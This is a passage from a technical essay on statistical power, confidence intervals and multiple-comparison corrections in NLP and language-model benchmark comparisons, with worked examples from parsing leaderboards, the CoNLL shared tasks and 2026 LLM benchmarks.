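In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the power of published comparisons on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. They collected 57 claims of a new best accuracy on GLUE from 14 papers. For each test set, they estimated how often a new model would disagree with the best existing one, then used that rate to estimate the smallest gain detectable with 80 percent power. They also fitted a regression to past gains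 to predict the next one. All gains in the table are in percentage points.

| Test set and task | Items | Detectable gain | Average claimed gain | Predicted next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI, pronoun reference | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 | −1.17 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2, sentiment | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| RTE, entailment | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| QNLI, answers to questions | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
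| MNLI (matched), entailment | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 | 0.53 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the average claimed gain was well below what the test set could detect, and Card and colleagues suggested enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2. The averages for the other tasks compare better with what their test sets could detect, partly because they include large early jumps such as the one BERT brought. Only QNLI had a test set large enough to detect its predicted next gain. These predictions are rough, as the negative value for WNLI shows.

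Most of the papers had not tested their gains for significance. Card and colleagues estimated that 46 percent of the 57 comparisons had adequate power and that about 51 percent of the gains would have been significant. They did not have the model outputs for every comparison, so both figures depend on estimated disagreement rates.

Their check on SQuAD 2.0 is more direct, because its organizers supplied disagreement rates for the submitted models. These rates were almost the same on development and test data, with a correlation of 0.99. Based on the development data, 19 of 143 submissions improved on the previous best by enough for the comparison to have 80 percent power. Of those 19, 14 (74 percent) were significantly better on the test data, compared with only 3 of the other 124.

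Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose a new model is truly 2 points better, the test set has 500 items, and on 10 percent of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The observed gain must be at least about 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant gain overstates the true one. Card and colleagues put the power at 25 percent and the average significant gain at 1.9 times the true gain, or nearly 4 points. With 2,000 items, power would be nearly 80 percent and the average significant gain only 1.1 times the true gain.

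If journals and conferences favor significant results, the published gains from small test sets will be too large on average, even when every paper runs the right test. When power is very low, the worse system also scores higher in some significant results.

### The top of the Penn Treebank leaderboard

The top three parsers on NLP-progress score 96.40, 96.38 and 96.34 F1, with gaps of 0.02 and 0.04 points. To convert these gaps into bracket counts, we need the number of brackets in the reference trees.

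In *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral* (Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues, 2012), one parser had a precision of 92.44 and a recall of 91.70 on section 23, with 7,250 missing or extra brackets in all. Those figures imply about 46,000 reference brackets, or 19 per sentence. As a rough check, *jp-evalb* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 101 reference brackets for the first five sentences, or about 20 per sentence.

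If both parsers propose about as many brackets as the reference has, 0.01 points of F1 corresponds to 4.6 correct brackets, so the lead of 0.02 points is about 9 brackets. A single misplaced phrase often makes several brackets wrong. In the parser that Kummerfeld and colleagues analyzed, each mistake caused 1.6 bracket errors on average, and those involving "and" or "or" caused 2.7. Nine more correct brackets mean about nine fewer missing brackets and nine fewer extra ones, so the lead may result from about a dozen parsing decisions in 2,416 sentences.

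Whether a test could detect such a lead depends on how many sentences the two parsers' scores differ on. In the simplest case, the parsers differ by one bracket in each of m sentences and tie on the rest, so the standard error of the lead is √m brackets. The table shows the largest m at which the lead would be significant and the largest at which the test would have 80 percent power if the true lead equaled the observed one.

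| F1 scores | Gap | Brackets | Most differing sentences for significance | Most for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.40 and 96.38 | 0.02 | 9 | 22 | 11 |
| 96.38 and 96.34 | 0.04 | 18 | 88 | 43 |
| 96.40 and 96.34 | 0.06 | 28 | 198 | 97 |

The difference between the top two parsers would be significant only if they scored the same on all but 22 sentences and the leader did better on about 16 of those. For the test to have 80 percent power to detect the difference, the second parser could hardly ever outscore the leader on a sentence. Two parsers with different architectures are very unlikely to agree that closely.

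Suppose instead that the two parsers differ by one bracket in each of 600 sentences, about a quarter of the test set. The standard error is then 24.5 brackets, or 0.053 points of F1. A gap would have to be 0.10 points to be significant and 0.15 points to be detectable with 80 percent power. If the parsers differ by two brackets in each of those sentences, both thresholds double.

Even in the one-bracket case, a true gap of 0.02 points would reach significance only about 7 percent of the time. A significant result would overstate the size of the gap at least fivefold, and about one in seven significant results would favor the wrong parser. Detecting a gap of 0.02 points with 80 percent power would take about 134,000 sentences, but the entire *Journal* treebank, as Bies and colleagues revised it, has 49,191.

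By contrast, the fourth-placed parser loses 0.49 points, or about 225 brackets, when it uses BERT instead of XLNet. A test on section 23 could easily detect that difference under either assumption. It is also about the size of gain that Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues found sufficient for significance with older parsers.

### Biased samples, chosen metrics and a stricter threshold

A large test set makes a chance result less likely, but the sample can still be unrepresentative. Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues found in *What's in a p-value in NLP?* that significance results depended on sample size, sentence length and which of several metrics researchers used.

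The mix of sentence lengths in a test set can produce a false finding. Suppose parser A is one point better on short sentences and parser B is one point better on long ones. The parsers tie on text with equal shares of both, but A leads by 0.4 points if short sentences make up 70 percent of the test data. Adding more sentences from the same source shrinks the standard error but not A's lead, so the false finding becomes more statistically significant.

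Researchers who can choose among metrics have extra chances to find a significant result. If two parsers are equally good and a team checks three unrelated scores at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 14 percent. Parsing scores are related, so the chance is lower, but still above 5 percent. Metrics can also disagree for good reason, as in Yeh's example, where one method was better on F1 and the other on precision.

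Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues estimated that a significance threshold of about 0.0025 would keep the risk of a false positive finding below 5 percent, assuming unbiased data and perfect metrics. The usual threshold of 0.05 doesn't achieve this because it only limits the share of useless ideas that pass the test, and useless ideas can still make up more than 5 percent of those that pass.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed improvements are real. A test with 80 percent power detects 80 of them, and a 5 percent false positive rate adds 45 of the other 900, so 36 percent of the significant findings are false. If power is only 25 percent, that share rises to 64 percent. With a false positive rate of 0.25 percent, only about 2 of the 900 appear significant, and the false share falls to 3 percent at 80 percent power and 8 percent at 25 percent power.

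The stricter threshold reduces power, raising the minimum detectable difference by 38 percent, from 4.4 to 6.1 points for 400 questions with 10 percent disagreement. Keeping the original sensitivity would take 1.9 times as many questions. The stricter threshold also does not correct for biased samples or poor metrics, and Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues acknowledged that a lower threshold would not be enough on its own.

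### Reporting the difference with an interval

Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, proposes that researchers report how much better one system is, with a confidence interval, and not only whether it is significantly better. The paired bootstrap can produce this interval with little extra work. The researcher sorts the score differences from the redrawn test sets and takes the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. Bestgen prefers a corrected version that handles skewed results better.

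In one of Bestgen's examples, two systems classified opinions in laptop reviews. One was almost 5 points more accurate, a statistically significant difference, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to about 8 points. The true advantage could therefore be large enough to justify a bigger model or too small to matter.

In another example, Bestgen removed one component from a system that estimates the strength of emotions in tweets, then repeated a ten-fold cross-validation twenty times with different random seeds. The loss in performance was significant in only 7 of the 20 repetitions, so a researcher who ran just one could have reached either conclusion. The intervals were more consistent, with an estimated loss of at most 0.018 (on a correlation scale) and a lower limit of at most 0.007 in every repetition. Removing a different component led to losses of 0.084 to 0.107, with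 lower limits of at least 0.062.

A 95 percent interval for a difference also gives the result of a significance test, because the difference is significant at 0.05 if the interval excludes zero. The extra information is most useful when the result is not significant. If the top two parsers on the leaderboard differ by one bracket in 600 sentences, the interval would run from −0.08 to +0.12 points of F1. Either parser could then be better, but probably by no more than about a tenth of a point. Reporting only "not significant" would leave open whether the test had missed a large difference.

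Bestgen also argues that intervals need no correction for multiple comparisons because they are not tests. This is hard to accept if readers use the intervals to pick winners, because checking ten intervals for one that excludes zero is the same as running ten tests.

### Intervals for small test sets

Many newer language model benchmarks have fewer than a few hundred questions because experts must write and check each one. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small test sets with known true accuracies and counted how often different kinds of confidence interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, 95 percent intervals based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. The rate was lower for smaller sets, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95 percent.

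The failure is easiest to see near the ends of the scale. The estimated standard error is zero when every answer is right, so a model that answers all 20 questions correctly gets an interval of zero width. For single scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s right answers and f wrong ones, it takes the middle 95 percent of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution.

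| Right answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

To compare two systems on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the systems' answers. They found that normal and bootstrap intervals for the difference were too narrow. For F1, they treat the counts of right and wrong decisions as a sample from unknown underlying proportions, generate many plausible sets of proportions, and compute F1 for each. This method assumes that decisions are independent, so parsing researchers cannot apply it directly to brackets from the same sentence.

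The simulations favor the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that those intervals assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that Bayesian coverage was generally at least as high as that of the normal approximation.

### Errors in the reference labels

All the calculations so far assume that the reference answers are correct. When systems make few mistakes, errors in the test set can account for a large share of their measured errors, because correct answers to mislabeled items are scored as wrong.

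*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem for the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in context. The team started from a test set that other researchers had already corrected once. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, three lexicographers reviewed them independently, and a change required two of the three to agree. As a result, the team changed 211 more labels and removed 56 unanswerable items.

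On the corrected data, the best language models scored about 95 percent, and paired tests found no significant difference among the top three model families. The lexicographers often disagreed on the hard items, with an agreement score of 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Philippov and colleagues also cite a correction of the CoNLL 2003 named-entity data that found an error rate in the test set comparable to that of the best models.

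No one seems to have published an error rate for the brackets in section 23. But even if only one in a thousand were wrong, that would be 46 brackets, five times the top parser's lead.

A gain smaller than the label error rate can still be meaningful. If a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a true difference δ appears as (1 − 2e)δ on average. With 3 percent of labels wrong, a 2-point gain shrinks to about 1.9 points, and the order of the systems stays the same on average.

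Systematic errors are more harmful. If annotators made the same mistake throughout the treebank, a parser that learns it from the training sections will score higher on section 23 than one that gets the structure right. A significance test can't distinguish this advantage from a real improvement, and a larger test set with the same annotation would only make the result more significant. When the gap is small, researchers can check by hand the sentences on which the two parsers differ, without knowing which parser produced which tree, and count how many of the higher-scoring parser's extra brackets are correct.

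## Comparing many systems or many datasets at once

A test at the 0.05 level wrongly separates two equally good systems about once in 20 tries. Leaderboards invite many such tests. Nine systems make 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, 36 independent tests would give at least one false positive with probability

1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84

and 1.8 false positives on average. Comparing two parsers on 36 treebanks carries the same risk.

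The tests on a leaderboard are not independent, because each of the nine systems appears in eight pairs. This somewhat lowers the chance of at least one false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good language models answering the same 400 questions. Six independent tests, one for each pair of models, would produce at least one false positive 26 percent of the time. The simulated rate was 19 percent, almost four times the intended 5 percent.

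### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose researchers compare all six pairs of four parsers and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. The p-values below are invented. Each of the last three columns gives one correction method's threshold for each position in that order.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
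| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five of the six differences are significant. The Bonferroni method compares every p-value with 0.05/6, and only 0.004 passes.

Holm's method works down the list:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/6.
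2. If it passes, compare the next one with 0.05/5, the one after that with 0.05/4, and so on.
3. Stop at the first failure. That difference and all those below it are not significant.

Here 0.004 and 0.009 pass and 0.027 fails, so two differences are significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method works up from the bottom:

1. Give position i the threshold 0.05 × i/6.
2. Starting with the largest p-value, look for the first one at or below its own threshold.
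3. Call that difference and every difference above it in the list significant.

The search skips 0.300 and 0.045 and stops at 0.031. Four differences are therefore significant, including the one with p = 0.027, even though that p-value is above its own threshold.

Bonferroni and Holm both guarantee at most a 5 percent chance of even one false positive in the whole list, however the tests depend on one another. Holm can use looser thresholds and still keep this guarantee. If n null hypotheses are true, all n are still on the list when Holm first rejects one of them, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/n. The chance that any of their n p-values falls below 0.05/n is at most 5 percent. Holm finds every difference that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

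The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure provides a weaker guarantee, limiting the false discovery rate to 5 percent. This rate is the average share of false positives among the results called significant. The proof covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. A researcher screening hundreds of comparisons may accept a few errors in return for more discoveries, but someone announcing that a particular parser beats another probably wants the stronger guarantee.

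### Counting the datasets on which a parser wins

Researchers who compare two parsers on several datasets often report the number of datasets with a significant difference. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) objected that this count has no limit on its error. They recommend reporting a lower bound on the number of datasets where one parser is truly better, with at most a 5 percent chance that the bound is too high.

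1. Test each of the N datasets separately for a difference in the first parser's favor, and sort the p-values.
2. For each number u from 1 to N, test the null hypothesis that the parser is better on fewer than u datasets. To do so, set aside the u − 1 smallest p-values, which real wins might explain, and ask whether the others could all be due to chance.
3. Report the largest u for which the test rejects this hypothesis, provided that it also rejects the hypothesis for every smaller u.

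There are two formulas for step 2. Writing p₍ᵤ₎ for the u-th smallest p-value, they are

Bonferroni: (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

Fisher: P( χ² ≥ −2 Σ ln p₍ᵢ₎ ), with i running from u to N

where χ² has 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. Bonferroni uses one p-value at a time and is valid for any datasets. Fisher adds up the evidence from all the remaining p-values, but requires the datasets to be independent.

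The parsing example uses outputs that Choi and colleagues had collected for seven kinds of text in OntoNotes. Mate had a higher UAS than Redshift on all seven, by 0.36 to 1.02 points. The two formulas give the following results for the seven p-values from Dror and colleagues.

| u | Text with the u-th smallest p-value | p-value | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magazines | 0.0046 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
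| 2 | Newswire | 0.0376 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 3 | Web text | 0.0823 | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| 4 | Telephone conversations | 0.0912 | 0.36 | 0.024 |
| 5 | Pivot text (the Bible) | 0.0969 | 0.29 | 0.045 |
| 6 | Broadcast conversations | 0.0979 | 0.20 | 0.083 |
| 7 | Broadcast news | 0.1662 | 0.17 | 0.166 |

Simple counting gives Mate two wins, Bonferroni at least one and Fisher at least five. Fisher's count is higher than the simple count because five p-values between 0.08 and 0.17, though not significant individually, would be unlikely to occur together by chance. Fisher's method does not identify the five datasets, so Dror and colleagues use Holm's method for that, and it identifies only magazines. At a significance level of 0.01, the simple count falls to one, Bonferroni's bound to zero and Fisher's to two. Where the gaps were large, as between Mate and the SpaCy parser, all three methods gave seven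 wins out of seven.

The bootstrap drew 500 sentences at a time from test sets of 280 to 2,327 sentences, so the p-values for the larger sets are probably too high, and five may underestimate Mate's true number of wins. Fisher's method also requires independence, which holds only for the test sentences. One lucky training run could raise Mate's score on several kinds of text at once, so the result applies to these trained parsers and not to the methods behind them.

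Fisher's method can find too many false wins when datasets overlap. Dror and colleagues simulated comparisons on 100 datasets, about two thirds of them correlated, with no real differences between systems. Simple counting found at least one win in 94 percent of the simulations, Fisher's method in 23 percent and Bonferroni in 5 percent. In a real comparison of two sentiment classifiers, where each of the 12 setups shared its test data with two others, simple counting gave ten wins and Bonferroni gave a lower bound of six.

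The tests must also be one-sided, because a two-sided test can count significant losses as wins. The p-values in the paper's tagging example were evidently two-sided. Dror and colleagues report that a tagger called MIMICK beat a rival on at least 16 of 23 languages by Fisher's method, but in their accuracy figures MIMICK was more accurate on only 13. Holm's method identified six languages as wins for MIMICK, yet the rival was more accurate on three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The parsing result does not have this problem, since Mate led on every kind of text.

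### Shared ranks in the CoNLL competitions

The CoNLL competitions of 2017 and 2018 ranked dozens of parsers by their average LAS over all the Universal Dependencies test sets, 81 in the first year and 82 in the second. The organizers used the paired bootstrap to decide which differences between averages were significant at the 0.05 level. Zeman, Popel and colleagues (2017), in *CoNLL 2017 Shared Task*, tested each pair of systems and drew lines in the results table between those that differed significantly. A year later, Zeman, Hajič and colleagues (2018), in *CoNLL 2018 Shared Task*, tested neighbors in the ranking and let systems share a rank when the difference between them was not significant.

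| Rank | System | Average LAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HIT-SCIR | 75.84 |
| 2 | TurkuNLP | 73.28 |
| 3 | UDPipe Future | 73.11 |
| 3 | LATTICE | 73.02 |
| 3 | ICS PAS | 73.02 |
| 6 | CEA LIST | 72.56 |

UDPipe Future's lead of 0.09 points was not significant, so three systems tied for third place. TurkuNLP's lead of 0.17 points over UDPipe Future was significant, even though their 95 percent intervals overlapped because each extended at least 0.11 points on either side of the score.

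These intervals are far too narrow to account for the choice of treebanks. HIT-SCIR averaged 84.37 on the 61 large treebanks and 23.88 on nine languages with little or no training data, so a different mix of treebanks could move its overall score by several points. The mix also affects the ranking. Stanford tied for seventh place overall but came second on the large treebanks. CUNI x-ling came 20th overall, below the organizers' baseline, but first on the nine low-resource languages.

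A significant difference in rank can also have a cause unrelated to parsing. In 2017 a software library apparently gave worse results on the evaluation machines than on those where the Uppsala team had trained its parser. Uppsala officially came 23rd with a score of 65.11, but without this problem it would have come ninth with 69.66. An error in recognizing the input language moved the ParisNLP system from sixth place to 27th.

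### Language model leaderboards in 2026

Instead of running a separate test on every pair of language models, Mandujano Reyes fits one statistical model to all the scores. The score of model m on question i in subject c is

s = μ + α_m + u_c + δ_i + ε

where μ is the overall average, α_m is the advantage of model m, u_c and δ_i measure how easy the subject and the question are, and ε is whatever remains. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines fixed effects (the α values, which the researcher wants to know) with random effects (the subjects and questions, treated as samples from larger populations). A first test asks whether the models differ at all. If they do, the researcher compares pairs, with a correction.

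Mandujano Reyes tried this on six language models of about 7 billion parameters, which scored between 23.8 and 29.1 percent on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The overall test was significant (p = 0.0005). Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly in paired tests without a correction, and 3 did with Bonferroni or Holm. Only 2 did under the mixed model with a Bonferroni correction, because the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

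The question term δ is essential. When Mandujano Reyes included only the subjects, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding the questions reduced it to 1.30, compared with 1.28 in an ordinary paired test. The mixed model therefore gives no extra precision for a complete table of scores like this one. It is more useful when questions come in groups of unequal size or some answers are missing. It also assumes that every pair of models has the same standard error, although Yeh found that variants of one system make more similar mistakes than unrelated systems do. Separate paired tests followed by Holm's method avoid that assumption.

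*evalci* reanalyzes nine published scores on MMLU, an older test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between systems adjacent in the ranking were not significant: 1.3 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 0.8 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

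These results don't show that a third of such rankings are noise. The three gaps have unadjusted p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so all 36 differences would have been significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. The test was also unpaired, because only the overall accuracies were public. If the models' answers had a correlation of just 0.1, all three gaps would have been significant in a paired test, even under Holm. The paper describes three as an upper bound.

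Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had task-level scores for *APEX-Accounting*, a benchmark of 160 bookkeeping tasks, so they could test every pair of models directly. They compared nine models, applied Benjamini-Hochberg to the 36 p-values, and found 34 significant differences. The two exceptions were Muse-Spark-1.1's lead of 1.2 points over GPT-5.6-Sol (interval −2.9 to 5.1) and GLM-5.2's lead of 1.9 points over Grok-4.5 (interval −1.6 to 5.4).

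Three other gaps between neighbors were only narrowly significant, including the 3.8-point lead of the top model, Claude-Fable-5. They would probably not have been significant under Holm's procedure. With 31 stronger results ranked ahead, the strongest of the three would need a p-value of 0.01 or less, and gaps of this size on 160 tasks more likely have p-values of about 0.04. A false discovery rate of 5 percent also allows an average of one or two errors among 34 findings, and errors are most likely among the narrowest gaps. The claim that Claude-Fable-5 is the best of the nine is therefore less secure than the count of 34 significant gaps out of 36 suggests.

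### Two pairs from a legal benchmark

In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 413 legal research questions. They counted an answer as correct only if it met every criterion set by attorneys and its citations passed a check. They then applied McNemar's test to each of the 12 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.5 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 31.2 percent. Only Sonnet was right on 57 questions, and only GLM on 27, so

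z = (57 − 27) / √(57 + 27) = 3.27

and p = 0.001. At the top of the table, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 42.9 to 40.0 percent. Only Opus was right on 52 questions and only GPT-5.5 on 39, which gives

z = (52 − 39) / √(52 + 39) = 1.36

and p = 0.17. With 91 disputed questions, Opus would have needed a net lead of 19, or about 4.6 points, to reach significance. Each model answered each question once, so neither p-value shows how far the ranking would change if the models ran again.

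The only other significant gap was between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 (p = 0.006). These p-values are uncorrected. After correction for 12 tests, the Sonnet result would remain significant under Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg, but the Gemini result would remain significant only under Benjamini-Hochberg.

The number 12 is less obviously right, because the researchers learned which models were neighbors only by looking at the scores, and a reader of the table can compare any of its 78 pairs. Bonferroni for 78 tests requires p ≤ 0.0006, and even the Sonnet result does not meet that threshold. It would probably still be significant under Holm, because 53 other pairs are further apart and most of them would be tested first, which loosens the threshold. The choice between Bonferroni and Holm can therefore decide the result when a correction covers all pairs.

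With 160 tasks, the accounting benchmark could distinguish most systems from those ranked next to them, while the legal benchmark could distinguish few with 413 questions. Much of the difference comes from scoring. Benchek and colleagues gave partial credit on an average of 13.7 criteria per accounting task and averaged three runs, which measures performance on each task much more finely than a single right-or-wrong verdict. Drozdov and colleagues had a good reason to use right-or-wrong verdicts for the legal questions despite the lost precision, since a lawyer can't rely on an answer that is mostly right.

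### A higher average is a narrow claim

A model can have a significantly higher average than another model and still score lower on most tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that calling a system "state of the art" implies more than having the best average. Oh proposes three checks on the differences between two models across k tasks.

- The effect size d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It should be above 0.2.
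- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the leader scores higher. It should be above 0.6.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase the lead. It should be above 0.2.

Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one task out of ten and trails by 1 point on each of the others. A has the higher average, by 0.1 points. But the effect size d is 0.03, A's win rate is 0.1, and removing the task A won reverses the order.

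Oh applied the three checks to the top models (up to 20) on ten public leaderboards, and calls a comparison fragile if it fails any check. The table's last column gives the share of model pairs that differ significantly in a Wilcoxon test across tasks, without a correction.

| Leaderboard | Field | Tasks | Fragile pairs | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Language models | 57 | 39% | 75% |
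| LiveBench | Language models | 21 | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| Open VLM | Images and text | 29 | 42% | 64% |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena, two classes | Tables of data | 30 | 61% | 44% |
| TabArena, several classes | Tables of data | 8 | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena, regression | Tables of data | 13 | 58% | 38% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Time series | 72 | 62% | 58% |
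| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Time series | 72 | 75% | 65% |

Across all ten leaderboards, slightly more than half of the comparisons were fragile. The two time series rows cover the same models and datasets, so they differ only because of the choice of error measure. Squaring the errors lets a few unusual datasets dominate the average. On HELM MMLU, the first and second models were 0.07 points apart, and fragility was most common among the top ten models.

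The checks are stricter than they look. If the differences between two models follow a normal distribution, a win rate above 0.6 requires d to be above 0.25, and a breakdown point above 0.2 requires d to be above 0.35. The breakdown check is therefore the stricter of the two, and pairs failed it most often on eight of the ten leaderboards. Oh reports that the fragility rate on HELM MMLU stayed above 30 percent when any one threshold was varied. Oh also states that the rate stays above 50 percent on all ten leaderboards even with the most lenient thresholds, but this conflicts with the table, where four are already below 50 percent at the standard settings.

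The checks also can't replace a significance test. On Open ASR, 54 percent of pairs passed all three, but only 9 percent differed significantly, because eight datasets are too few to rule out chance. On HELM MMLU, at least 14 percent of pairs were both significant and fragile. The three quantities describe how much a lead varies from task to task, and this variation doesn't shrink as tasks are added. Consistent with this, Oh found about the same fragility on HELM MMLU with 7 subjects as with 57.

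Someone choosing a model may only need the best average, an objection Oh accepts in part. The average is a reasonable guide when the person's own work resembles the leaderboard's mix of tasks, but a school looking for a chemistry tutor should look at the chemistry score. Oh's main request is that researchers write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have established, and report win rates and effect sizes with the average.

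### Ranks, tiers and ranges

Drozdov and colleagues conclude that their leaderboard supports tiers rather than a strict order. Their two significant gaps would divide the 13 models into a top group of three, a middle group of seven and a bottom group of three. But treating the middle seven as equal would be a worse mistake than ranking them, because their scores range from 31.2 percent for GLM-5.2 to 20.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That difference is larger than the significant gap between Sonnet and GLM-5.2, and it exceeds three standard errors even without pairing, although adjacent models in the group have similar scores.

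Any ranking that tests only neighboring systems can have this problem, because A can be statistically indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C. It did little harm in the 2018 parsing competition, where the three systems in third place were within 0.09 points of one another, but a longer chain of small gaps would have produced a misleading tie.

Giving each system a range of possible ranks avoids the problem. A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number significantly worse. The next table gives these ranks for *APEX-Accounting*, first with all 34 significant differences and then without the three narrow ones that would probably not be significant after Holm correction.

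| Model | Score | Range, 34 differences | Range, 31 differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Fable-5 | 56.4 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Muse-Spark-1.1 | 52.6 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.5 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 48.0 | 4 | 3–4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Grok-4.5 | 40.8 | 5–6 | 5–7 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 37.0 | 7 | 6–7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 32.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4 | 9 | 9 |

No division into tiers would be accurate for the last column. GPT-5.6-Sol overlaps with the models on both sides of it, yet Claude-Fable-5 is significantly better than GPT-5.6-Sol, and Muse-Spark-1.1 is significantly better than Claude-Opus-4.8. The ranges keep this information and show that first place depends on the choice of correction.

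Giving each system a range of ranks requires results for every pair, and therefore item-level scores for every system. If only systems next to each other in the ranking have been compared, shared ranks are a reasonable substitute when the scores within each group are close. A strict order is still useful to someone who must pick one system, because the highest scorer remains the best guess even when its lead is not significant, although the winner's curse probably inflates its score. To judge a published claim that one system is better than another, a reader also needs the size of the difference, its confidence interval and the number of comparisons made.

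## Reporting the best of many attempts

The winner's curse affects both the top score on a leaderboard and the score a researcher reports from the best of ten training runs. Its size depends on how many scores are compared and how much they vary.

### How far luck lifts the best score

Suppose the scores of k independent runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best score is then

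E[best of k] = μ + e_k σ, with e_k = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The last row of the table assumes that σ is 0.15 points.

| Number of runs k | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_k, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |
| Expected gain, in points | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

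The best of ten runs therefore scores about 0.23 points above the average run, with no change to the parser. If some of the random variation is common to all the runs, so that their scores have a correlation of ρ, the gain shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times that size.

The best score overstates the method's performance by the full 0.23 points, but it overstates the quality of that one trained parser only by the part that comes from noise in the test sentences. If half of the variance between runs reflects real differences in quality, the chosen run is truly about 0.12 points better than average, and its score overstates its quality by another 0.12.

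The same calculation applies to the top four parsers on NLP-progress. Suppose again that any two differ by one bracket in each of 600 sentences, which gives the difference between their scores a standard error of 0.053 points. If all four were equally good, the top one would lead their average by 0.04 points through luck, and the first and last would be 0.08 points apart. The actual gaps are 0.04 and 0.07 points.

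### Unequal tuning

Selection also distorts a comparison when one system gets more attempts than the other. If researchers try 50 settings of a new parser and 5 of the baseline, and the scores of both vary by 0.15 points between settings, the new parser gains an expected advantage of 0.16 points on the development set. Some of that advantage may carry over to the test set because the new parser is better tuned. A significance test can then detect a real difference between the two trained parsers that is unrelated to their architectures.

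Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, showed how much this can matter. They compared three recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was the usual baseline. The recurrent highway network and the NAS cell, which was designed by an automated search, were newer and had better published scores. They tuned all three with the same automatic tool, using about 1,500 trials for a typical model. The table shows perplexity on Penn Treebank text, where lower is better. The retuned models have 24 million parameters.

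| Architecture | Best earlier score | Parameters | Retuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 28 million | 58.3 |
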